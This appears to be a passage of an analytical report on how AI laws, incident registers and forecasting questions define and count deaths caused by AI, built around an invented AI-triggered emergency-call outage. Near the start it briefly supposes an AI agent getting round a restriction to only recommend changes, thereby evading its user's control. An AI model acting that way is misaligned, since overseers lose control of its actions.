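- evaded the control of its developer or user
- without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it

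Changing a setting by mistake doesn't fall under any of these. An engineer who carelessly did the same might be charged with involuntary manslaughter, but manslaughter is not on the list.

The result could be reversed if the phone company had told the agent only to recommend changes and the agent had found a way round that restriction, because it would then have evaded its user's control. SB 53 also requires developers to report a "loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury, even if only one person dies, but it doesn't define the term. In ordinary usage, an agent that stays within its permissions is not out of control, though lawyers could argue that an agent making fatal mistakes is.

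The lawmakers had reasons to keep the list short. SB 53 grew out of a debate about AI that helps terrorists, attacks computers or escapes its developers' control. Developers can test for those dangers before releasing a model, but they can't test every phone network that a customer might connect the model to. Outages also have their own regulators. But with such a short list, the official tally of AI catastrophes could stay at zero even after a series of accidents that each killed hundreds of people.

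The threshold of 50 people is also hard to apply. The invented case assumes that all 60 people would have lived without the outage, but in a real outage 60 might be the number who died after failing to get through. If half of them would have died anyway, the outage killed 30, and whether the incident meets the threshold depends on how many survivors were seriously injured. The words "a single incident" may also exclude slow harm, such as 500 deaths over three years, no two on the same day, because an AI system wrongly stopped people's benefits.

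New York's RAISE Act has had two quite different versions. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the 60 deaths would have been too few. But it covered a broader range of conduct, including autonomous acts that would be crimes of recklessness or gross negligence if a person committed them. An outage that killed 120 people might have qualified if a human engineer would have been reckless to make the change that caused it.

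Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended Act largely follows California's, with a threshold of more than 50 people and the narrower list. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The 60 deaths now exceed the threshold, but the agent's conduct no longer qualifies.

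### Human choices between the AI and the deaths

The original RAISE Act also had a rule about intervening human actors, similar to the courts' doctrine of intervening acts. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. If the agent had recommended the setting and a tired technician had approved it, the developer would have struggled to defend itself by pointing to the technician, because such approvals are common and therefore foreseeable. The amendments replaced the definition that contained this rule, so lawyers now have to ask what "materially contribute" means when a technician is involved.

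Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining “Killer AI”*, suggest counting human actions instead. They would hold an AI system that works only through information directly responsible for a harm if the number of human actions needed to cause the harm after the system's output is below a threshold. The threshold rises with the severity of the harm, so it takes more human actions to clear a system of mass deaths than of one injury. They leave the numbers to a panel of developers, academics and legislators.

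If the agent changes the setting itself, the count of human actions is zero. If the technician approves the change, it is one, which by their account still makes the AI directly responsible. The method is easy to use, but the number of actions is a poor guide to how much the AI mattered, because a technician who approves everything adds an action but no protection. The method also oddly lets the severity of the outcome affect who counts as having caused it. The same series of human actions could be long enough to clear the AI if the outage injured one person, but not if it killed 60. Severity is a good reason to take more care beforehand, but it doesn't change the chain of events.

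Summers and Coronado's main real example is Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who took her own life in 2017 after Instagram and Pinterest had recommended many posts about self-harm and suicide. They count one human action after the algorithms' output. The coroner reached a similar conclusion in 2022 without counting human actions, finding that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Coroners apply the same standard to late ambulances, and the coroner needed no special rule for AI to apply it here.

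### When a European court may presume causation

The 60 families may care more about compensation than about reports. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer liable for deaths caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether that directive covered software as a product. But an old agent can become a new product if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

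A family has to prove that the agent was defective, that a relative died, and that the defect caused the death. The court can help in several ways:

1. If the family's claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. If the family proves a defect, and the death is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the death.
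3. If proof is still excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is *likely*. The court then presumes it.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. They should help most with the early part of the chain, from the agent to the outage. Families can't realistically explain how an AI model works internally, and the Directive's preamble gives having to do so as an example of excessive difficulty. The disclosure rule also makes it risky for a developer to withhold its logs.

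The presumptions may help less in proving the later part of the causal chain, because a heart attack is not a typical result of a wrong network setting. A court might take a broader view, that death from lack of an ambulance is to be expected when emergency calls fail. Even then, the maker could rebut the presumption by showing that a patient's heart had stopped twenty minutes before anyone tried to call.

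The Directive doesn't let the maker reduce what it owes a family on the grounds that a third party, such as the phone company that had no backup, contributed to the death. It also sets no minimum number of deaths, so a court could use it to attribute a single death to software even if California's and New York's laws wouldn't cover it. But this happens only if the family sues, and the court can find the product defective without deciding whether the fault lay in the AI or in the ordinary code around it.

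### What the registers would record

The OECD defines an *AI incident* as an event, or series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. If someone dies, it is a serious incident. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is a *hazard*. The EU's wording is similar, but the OECD's includes the *use* of AI, so it covers cases in which nothing went wrong with the AI. The hospital deaths after a rushed patch could count because people had used AI to find the flaws. Many other deaths could count too, since nearly every large organisation probably uses AI somewhere.

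The OECD's monitor covers less than the OECD's definition does, because it uses AI to pick out incidents from news articles and so can include only events that reporters have covered. Reporters would cover an outage with 60 deaths, but they rarely write about someone who dies alone after losing a benefit.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public. Its editors accept an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so nobody has to prove that the AI caused it. The database would probably miss the 60 deaths at first, because early reports would describe a network fault. It could also list accidents that had nothing to do with AI. After the American ground stop of November 2026, many people blamed an AI planning tool that later evidence cleared. Editors could accept that allegation under their rule, and would then have to correct the entry.

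In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched both of these sources and a third, the AIAAIC Repository, for incidents linked directly or indirectly to deaths. AIAAIC also covers algorithms and automation that are not AI. Tuovinen sorted the results into five groups: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents.

Robots were by far the largest group, with more than 50 incidents, but AI did not control many of the robots involved. Most industrial robots run ordinary programs, and surgeons operate surgical robots remotely. Well over 30 of the incidents were crashes of vehicles with self-driving features, mostly Teslas, and it is often unclear whether Autopilot was on. About 15 involved military uses, where a person nearly always made the decision to attack. Some incidents killed no one, such as a man's attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after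 a chatbot had encouraged him.

The 60 deaths would fit best under essential services. That group includes a staffing algorithm at a chain of care homes, a ranking system for liver transplants and the Indian ration cards linked to Aadhaar. Tuovinen warns that AI's role is not clear in all of these cases, and the ration cards are a good example. None of the study's examples is a network outage. That could mean AI has not yet caused a fatal one, but the search would have missed some anyway because it relied on words such as "dead", "fatal" and "kill", which don't appear in an article written before anyone has linked the outage to a death.

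Tuovinen calls the findings tentative, and one person did all the sorting. The study counts incidents rather than people, so a crash that killed one driver and a bombing campaign that killed thousands can each be one entry. It is useful for seeing the ways in which people have blamed AI for deaths, but not for estimating how many people died. It would overlap little with the EU's official reports, because vehicle crashes make up much of its biggest category, robots, and Article 73 leaves those crashes to other laws.

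### Broad reports or strict proof?

The argument for collecting reports broadly is that logs and other evidence can disappear before a coroner rules. Article 73 addresses this by requiring providers to report a death as soon as they suspect a causal link, and within ten days of learning of the incident. They must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect an investigation. Pooled reports can also reveal patterns. If forty hospitals use the same software and each sees one puzzling death, staff at each hospital have no reason to suspect the software.

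The case for requiring strict proof is that weak reports also do harm. The Commission worries about receiving reports that call for no action, and wants the word "serious" to filter them out. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry finds many terms in the EU's definition vague. Companies that don't know what to report may report everything or nothing. People also quote numbers out of context, as when a headline presented 2,030 deaths after Robodebt letters as suicides.

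Suppose AI had some part in the care of 10,000 people who died in hospitals, and caused 20 of those deaths.

| What the register accepts | Reports | Deaths caused by AI that it includes | Deaths caused by AI that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any death where AI was involved | 10,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Deaths where someone suspects AI | 200 | 16 | 4 |
| Deaths where AI is proven to be the cause | 5 | 5 | 15 |

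The first register is complete but useless, because no one can investigate 10,000 deaths. The third has no false entries, but as a death toll it would be too low by a factor of four. Suspicion is the best entry rule of the three because investigators can reject 184 mistaken reports later, but they can't easily recover 11 deaths that nobody recorded at the time.

Drug regulators have worked this way for decades, collecting reports of suspected side effects and warning that a report doesn't prove the drug was responsible. They find real dangers from these reports, but people ignore the warning. During the Covid-19 pandemic, campaigners presented deaths reported to VAERS, the American register of suspected vaccine side effects, as deaths that the vaccines had caused.

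A register of AI deaths could reduce that risk by giving each death a status, such as suspected, probable, established or ruled out, and by recording separately whether the AI acted, gave advice or changed the conditions in which people worked. Companies may be more willing to file early if a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission already says this about serious incident reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which covers the duty on makers of general-purpose models. A register can also leave a case open until the evidence comes in, whereas a forecasting question has to end in a yes or a no. If Australia had kept a register for the Optus outage, it would have shown four suspected deaths in September 2025 and two by December, with the reason the police had ruled out each of the others.

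## How do forecasters define and estimate mass deaths caused by AI?

A forecasting question needs an answer, usually by a fixed date, so its author must decide in advance what will count as a death caused by AI. The written rules for deciding the answer are called *resolution criteria*. They serve much the same purpose as the definitions in AI laws, but anyone can write them.

Most of the public questions are on Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines people's probability estimates into a community forecast. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability.

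### What the questions ask

The largest group of forecasters answered the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. To count, the event must cause at least 100 deaths, at least $1 billion in damage, or both. The AI must also behave unexpectedly, and disasters due to human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI, don't count. In January 2025, 136 forecasters put the chance of such an event at 80 per cent.

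The forecast was still 80 per cent that autumn, according to the list of related questions beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023). The same list gave 40 per cent for a stricter version that requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. That version had stood at 25 per cent a year earlier, according to the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024).

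Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has a similar threshold, but the incident must be a "direct consequence" of the AI's decisions, actions or output, and must be one that would not have happened without the AI's involvement. Ordinary software bugs and simple tools such as speech recognition don't count. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, which is added to the other losses. In July 2025 traders gave a 34 per cent chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2026 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030.

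In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers for ranges they were 90 per cent sure of, as well as probabilities. One question was how many thousand deaths, or billions of dollars in damage, an AI system would cause within three days. The AI must be the "primary cause", by which Carlini means legally or morally at fault. A bridge collapse counts if an AI designed the bridge and nobody reviewed the design, but not if an engineer reviewed it and signed it off, because the engineer is then at fault. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* copied the question with a 2027 deadline. In December 2025 its three traders gave a 64 per cent chance that the worst case would be under 100 deaths or $100 million in damage, and a 15 per cent chance that it would reach at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion.

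Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* counts deaths, not financial losses. A user called cc6 posted the question, using a definition of loss of life from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that catalogues risks from AI. It resolves yes only if an official report or a major news organisation names AI as a primary cause of at least 1,000 deaths, in one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents. Diffuse harm, such as a recommendation system that worsens people's mental health, counts only if an investigation ties a specific death toll mainly to that system.

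Although these conditions look demanding, the market's price in February 2026 was 73 per cent, well above the 40 per cent on Metaculus for 1,000 deaths *or* $200 billion. The later deadline explains some of the gap. One trader also bet on yes because of AI weapons in Ukraine, which most people wouldn't think of as an accident. In December 2025, cc6 had ruled that deaths caused by a fleet of self-driving cars could add up to 1,000 over the years and produce a yes, even if the fleet reduced net deaths by being safer than human drivers. That ruling is hard to reconcile with "one incident or a clearly linked chain". The market had only about six traders, so its price was weak evidence.

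All of these odds predate the outages of November 2026, and the forecasts may have moved since.

### How one outage resolves

The table compares three cases. In the first, the phone company's AI agent cuts off the emergency number for ten hours, killing 60 people, and we assume the outage also does $450 million of damage. In the second, an outage does more damage but kills nobody. In the third, an AI system wrongly stops people's benefits, causing 1,500 deaths spread evenly over a year.

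| Question | 60 deaths, $450 million | No deaths, $1.2 billion | 1,500 deaths over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "AI malfunction" | No | Yes | Yes, if the whole year is one "event" |
| Manifold, "direct consequence" | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because separate incidents can't be added together |
| Carlini, "primary cause" | 0.45 | 1.2 | About 0.01 |
| Manifold, "blamed" for 1,000 deaths | No | No | Only if an investigation attributes the deaths to the system |

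The phone outage misses both of the Metaculus thresholds, but it passes Manifold's because of the way that question adds deaths to losses:

60 × $10 million + $450 million = $1.05 billion

Carlini's question gives a low figure for the benefits case because only about 12 of the 1,500 people die in any three days.

The middle column is the most likely to be misunderstood. The Metaculus question can resolve yes on financial damage alone, so a newspaper would be wrong to report the 80 per cent forecast as an 80 per cent chance that AI will kill 100 people. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which did not involve AI, shows how easily an outage can pass a money threshold. The insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, and nobody has established that it killed anyone. If an AI agent had sent out that faulty update on its own, the question could have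 resolved yes with no known deaths.

The thresholds also equate a death with very different amounts of money. One death counts the same as $1 million of damage in Carlini's question, $10 million in the two questions with a $1 billion threshold, and $200 million in the harder Metaculus version. Someone who expects AI failures to be expensive but rarely fatal should give the last a much lower probability. Some questions leave out deaths. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers only damage of more than $100 million in 2026, and traders put the probability at 25 per cent in May.

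The answers change again if a tired technician approved the agent's mistake. Under Carlini's rule, the deaths would probably be the technician's fault, and the Metaculus exclusion for negligence might also apply. The "blamed" question could still resolve yes if enough people died, because it covers cases where people follow an AI's advice. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which asks about a million deaths, excludes incidents in which operators ignored known risks. This exclusion is odd because such operators are likely to have more accidents than others.

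### Deaths without a named victim

Metaculus' *Will a cyberattack directly cause one or more deaths in 2022?* resolved no. Its 59 forecasters had put the chance at 16 per cent, so they were on the right side. But a cyberattack probably did kill somebody that year. The ransomware study of American hospitals implies about 12 deaths a year among Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. If attacks were as common and as deadly in 2022, the chance that they killed none of these patients was

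e^(−12) ≈ 1 in 160,000

Even at the low end of the study's statistical range, about three deaths a year, the chance of no deaths would be around 4 per cent. The word "directly" may exclude some deaths from delayed care, but the bigger problem is that victims can't be identified from a statistical estimate, and the estimate comes late. The study's lead researcher first discussed the results publicly in 2023, after the question had closed, so the answer "no" meant that nobody had shown a death by the time it closed.

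Short deadlines make this worse. In *Between 4 March 2022 and 4 September 2022, will a NATO member* (2022), Good Judgment Open asked whether a NATO country would accuse Russia of a cyberattack on it that killed at least five people. The deaths, the accusation and at least part of the attack had to fall within those six months. King's College Hospital took about a year to confirm one death after the Synnovis attack, so a slow but correct investigation could easily have missed that deadline.

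Strict wording can have the same effect. In the comments on Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, one trader objected that nothing would ever meet the "directly and unambiguously" standard. The author replied that the phrase was there to keep out rumours. The aim is fair, but the cause of a death several steps removed from the software is nearly always ambiguous, so the deaths that meet this standard will mostly be from crashes.

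A question can avoid the problem by counting the intermediate event instead of deaths. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked about attacks before 2025 that used large language models in an important way. One death, $10 million of damage or a medical facility unable to carry on its basic functions would have been enough for a yes, according to the criteria in Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. This question also resolved no, and that answer is easier to trust because journalists can find out within days whether a hospital has stopped working. However, a yes would not have shown how many patients died.

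Questions that count statistical deaths need a rule for handling uncertainty. Both estimates of Spain's excess deaths in the Iberian blackout were above 100, but their intervals extended well below 100. A question about "at least 100 deaths" would resolve yes if it used the best estimates, but no if it required the whole interval to be above 100. None of the criteria described here specifies which standard to use.

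### A forecast built from steps

Forecasters often break an event into steps and multiply the probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, a large AI-triggered outage has a 30 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years. If one happens, it has a 20 per cent chance of killing at least 100 people. If it does, there is a 25 per cent chance that an official body says so before the question closes.

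caused = 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 per cent

blamed = 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1.5 per cent

Two forecasters who agree completely about AI can still give answers that differ by a factor of four if one is forecasting deaths caused by AI and the other is forecasting official findings that AI caused deaths.

One Samotsvety forecaster used the same method for a much larger disaster. The forecaster put the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at about 40 per cent, and the chance that AI would then kill a million people at about 70 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 28 per cent. The group's six forecasters put the chance of an AI calamity at between 1 and 40 per cent. Their plain average is 17 per cent, but the group used a form of geometric mean, which gives low estimates more weight, and got 9.7 per cent.

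Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose society is equally likely to come to rely on AI lightly or heavily.

| | Chance of a large outage | Chance that an outage kills 100 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reliance on AI | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Heavy reliance on AI | 50 per cent | 35 per cent | 17.5 per cent |
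| Average | 30 per cent | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |

The averages are the 30 and 20 per cent used above, but the chance of both is 9 per cent, not 6. This is because an outage is a sign that society relies heavily on AI, and outages are deadlier in that future. A forecaster who accounted for this would use 30 per cent for the second step instead of 20.

The 6 per cent also covers only one route to mass death. AI might kill 100 people through crashes, bad medical advice, withdrawn benefits or attacks on hospitals. If each of these four routes has an independent 3 per cent chance, the total is

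1 − 0.94 × 0.97⁴ ≈ 17 per cent

The estimate for "blamed" also omits cases in which officials blame AI for deaths it didn't cause. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an ordinary software failure kills 100 people and, if it does, a 2 per cent chance that an official body wrongly blames AI. That adds 0.8 percentage points to the original 1.5 per cent. The false accusations against the FAA's planning tool after the American ground stop suggest that forecasters should estimate this possibility separately.

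Splitting a forecast into more steps doesn't always improve it. Ten steps at 80 per cent each multiply to 11 per cent, and people are often reluctant to rate any step at 99 per cent, even when it nearly follows from the one before, so a long list of steps with cautious-looking probabilities can make almost anything seem unlikely.

### Past outages as a guide

The 20 per cent chance that an outage kills 100 people shouldn't be a pure guess, because large outages have happened before. Suppose a forecaster lists 20 of them and finds none known to have killed that many. The true rate need not be zero. A common rule for such cases, due to the mathematician Laplace, adds one success and one failure to the record:

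(0 + 1)/(20 + 2) ≈ 4.5 per cent

Using this in place of 20 per cent cuts the "caused" forecast from 6 to 1.4 per cent.

The risk estimate depends heavily on which outages are counted. The background to dschwarz and will_aldred's question, which Manifold reproduces, gives as precedents three cyberattacks that did not involve AI, on an American fuel pipeline, England's health service and airline websites. A failed airline website is very unlikely to kill anyone, so including such cases makes outages look safer than they are. A list limited to failures of power, hospitals and emergency calls would be shorter but more relevant, and would include the New York and Iberian blackouts, whose estimated death tolls are close to or above 100. The lack of known deaths is also weak evidence of safety, because nobody has estimated the deaths from most outages.

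Forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that people would widely attribute a disaster costing over $1 billion to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and the question resolved no. That result is a poor guide to the late 2020s, when AI systems are far more capable and do much more of the world's work.

A defect in a widely used AI model could hit many hospitals or phone companies at once, and staff who have come to rely on AI may have forgotten how to work without it. Both are reasons to forecast above the historical rate. The main reason to stay near it is that operators may keep AI away from the most dangerous controls. Carlini (2025) reports that many of his readers expected this, and he hoped they were right but wasn't sure he believed it. The FAA's planning tool fits their expectation, since it only gives advice. Carlini's readers were also generally overconfident. On a question about programming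 contests, they were supposed to give ranges they were 90 per cent sure of, but the ranges were so narrow that at most half could contain the true answer.

### The claim that a long blackout would kill 90 per cent of Americans

A small chance of an enormous disaster can dominate an average. The Manifold copy of Carlini's question displayed an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, although traders thought the most likely result was under 100 deaths. Almost all of that toll comes from the top category, which had a 5 per cent chance. The calculation requires disasters in that category to average about 2.8 million deaths or $2.8 trillion. Forecasts that include such disasters depend on claims about them that few people check.

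The best-known claim about deaths from outages is that a year-long national blackout would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans. It comes from a debate about *electromagnetic pulses* (EMPs), bursts of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can wreck electrical equipment. Solar storms can have similar effects on power grids. The debate wasn't about AI, but forecasting deaths from an AI-triggered grid collapse requires the same kind of estimate.

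People usually credit the estimate to the EMP Commission, a panel that Congress set up to study the threat. Peter Pry, a former staff member of the commission, did so in May 2015 testimony quoted in Energy Skeptic's *EMP Commission estimates nationwide blackout lasting 1 year could kill up to*. He had given the same figure a year earlier in *Electromagnetic Pulse*, without a calculation (Pry, 2014). The former CIA director James Woolsey also credited the commission (Woolsey, 2015). According to Power Magazine, he told senators there were "essentially two estimates", two-thirds of the population and 90 per cent.

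An exchange at a July 2004 hearing shows how the figures arose. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett recalled that the physicist Lowell Wood, one of the commissioners, had said the population would shrink after an attack until the surviving technology could support it. Bartlett suggested a fall of two-thirds. Wood replied that the country's population had been almost ten times smaller in the late 19th century. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019), by Pry, Woolsey and the commission's chairman, William Graham, quotes the exchange.

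Wood told a Senate hearing the next year that an attack might kill 90 per cent of Americans. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005), he also gave the commission's own, vaguer estimate of deaths from more than a year without power: "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more".

At a 2008 hearing, Bartlett described the unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which 90 per cent of Americans die within a year of an attack, and asked whether that was realistic. Graham answered that it was "in the correct range", but added that "we don't have experience" of such a loss, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). The novel's author, William Forstchen, later repeated the figure while promoting a video game, as The National Interest's *The World Won't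 End* reports. Wood had used the same figure three years before the hearing, but Graham's answer made the novel look like confirmation of it.

The number comes from a comparison with the past. Graham said that about 30 million people, or 10 per cent of 300 million, could survive in a basically rural economy. The United States had about 30 million people around 1860, but 50 million by 1880 and 76 million by 1900, so Wood was well off in saying that the population was "almost" ten times smaller. More importantly, the technology of 1880 could have fed more people than the country had, since it was exporting grain and still filling up with immigrants. On the other hand, people in 1880 had horses, hand tools and the skills to use them, which most Americans now lack. Old census figures therefore can't show how many people would die.

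### Are real blackouts too short and too small to compare?

If a national blackout killed people every day at the rate of New York's in 2003, which caused about 90 deaths in a city of 8 million, the toll over a year would be

90 × (330 million/8 million) × 365 ≈ 1.4 million

or about 0.4 per cent of the population. In Puerto Rico, where some places had no power for months after Hurricane Maria, the excess deaths came to about 0.09 per cent of the population. That is a thousandth of the share in the EMP claim, and the blackout did not cause all of them.

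The advocates themselves make a similar leap. The Washington Examiner's *Warning* put the toll of an EMP attack at 574 deaths a day in its headline and over 200 million in a year in its text. At 574 deaths a day, about 210,000 people would die in a year, so nearly all of the larger figure must come from the collapse of society rather than the effects that the daily toll measures.

Pry told the Senate hearing that past blackouts might be a poor guide to a national one. After Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, help came from the rest of the country, which still had power. Pry called this the "edge effect". In a national blackout, there would be no area with power nearby to send help. Graham said that in the 2003 blackout, protective equipment shut off the grid before anything was damaged, so engineers could restore it within two days. An EMP might destroy hundreds of large transformers,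 which normally take a year or two to replace.

Both points are good reasons not to multiply New York's daily toll by 365. Deaths could rise sharply once shops run out of food, generators run out of fuel and water stops flowing, and none of that happened in 2003. Puerto Rico's longer outage is a better test of how duration affects deaths, but ships and aircraft brought in fuel, food and generators throughout.

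Still, the lack of a precedent doesn't make 90 per cent more likely than 5 or 50. For 90 per cent to die, the power would have to stay off nearly everywhere for a year, with almost no repairs, rationing or foreign aid, while farms and water systems failed too. Wood himself said that the effects of an attack could range from an ordinary blackout to national destruction, and that the predictions involved a lot of extrapolation. At the same hearing, Peter Fonash, the official responsible for emergency communications, said that tests indicated serious disruption of the phone network followed by rapid recovery.

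Small blackouts can also be deadlier than they seem. Wood's example of a mild outcome was a blackout like the one "a couple of years ago", with "essentially no loss of life". He seems to have meant the 2003 blackout, and he made the remark seven years before Anderson and Bell estimated how many people it killed in New York.

A forecaster can start with the measured tolls, then raise them for longer outages, lost water supplies and the absence of outside help, giving a range at each step. The forecaster should state the chance of the blackout separately from the share of people it would kill, so that readers can see how much each affects the result. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a year-long national blackout, expected deaths are 3,300 if the blackout would kill 1 per cent of people and 297,000 if it would kill 90 per cent.
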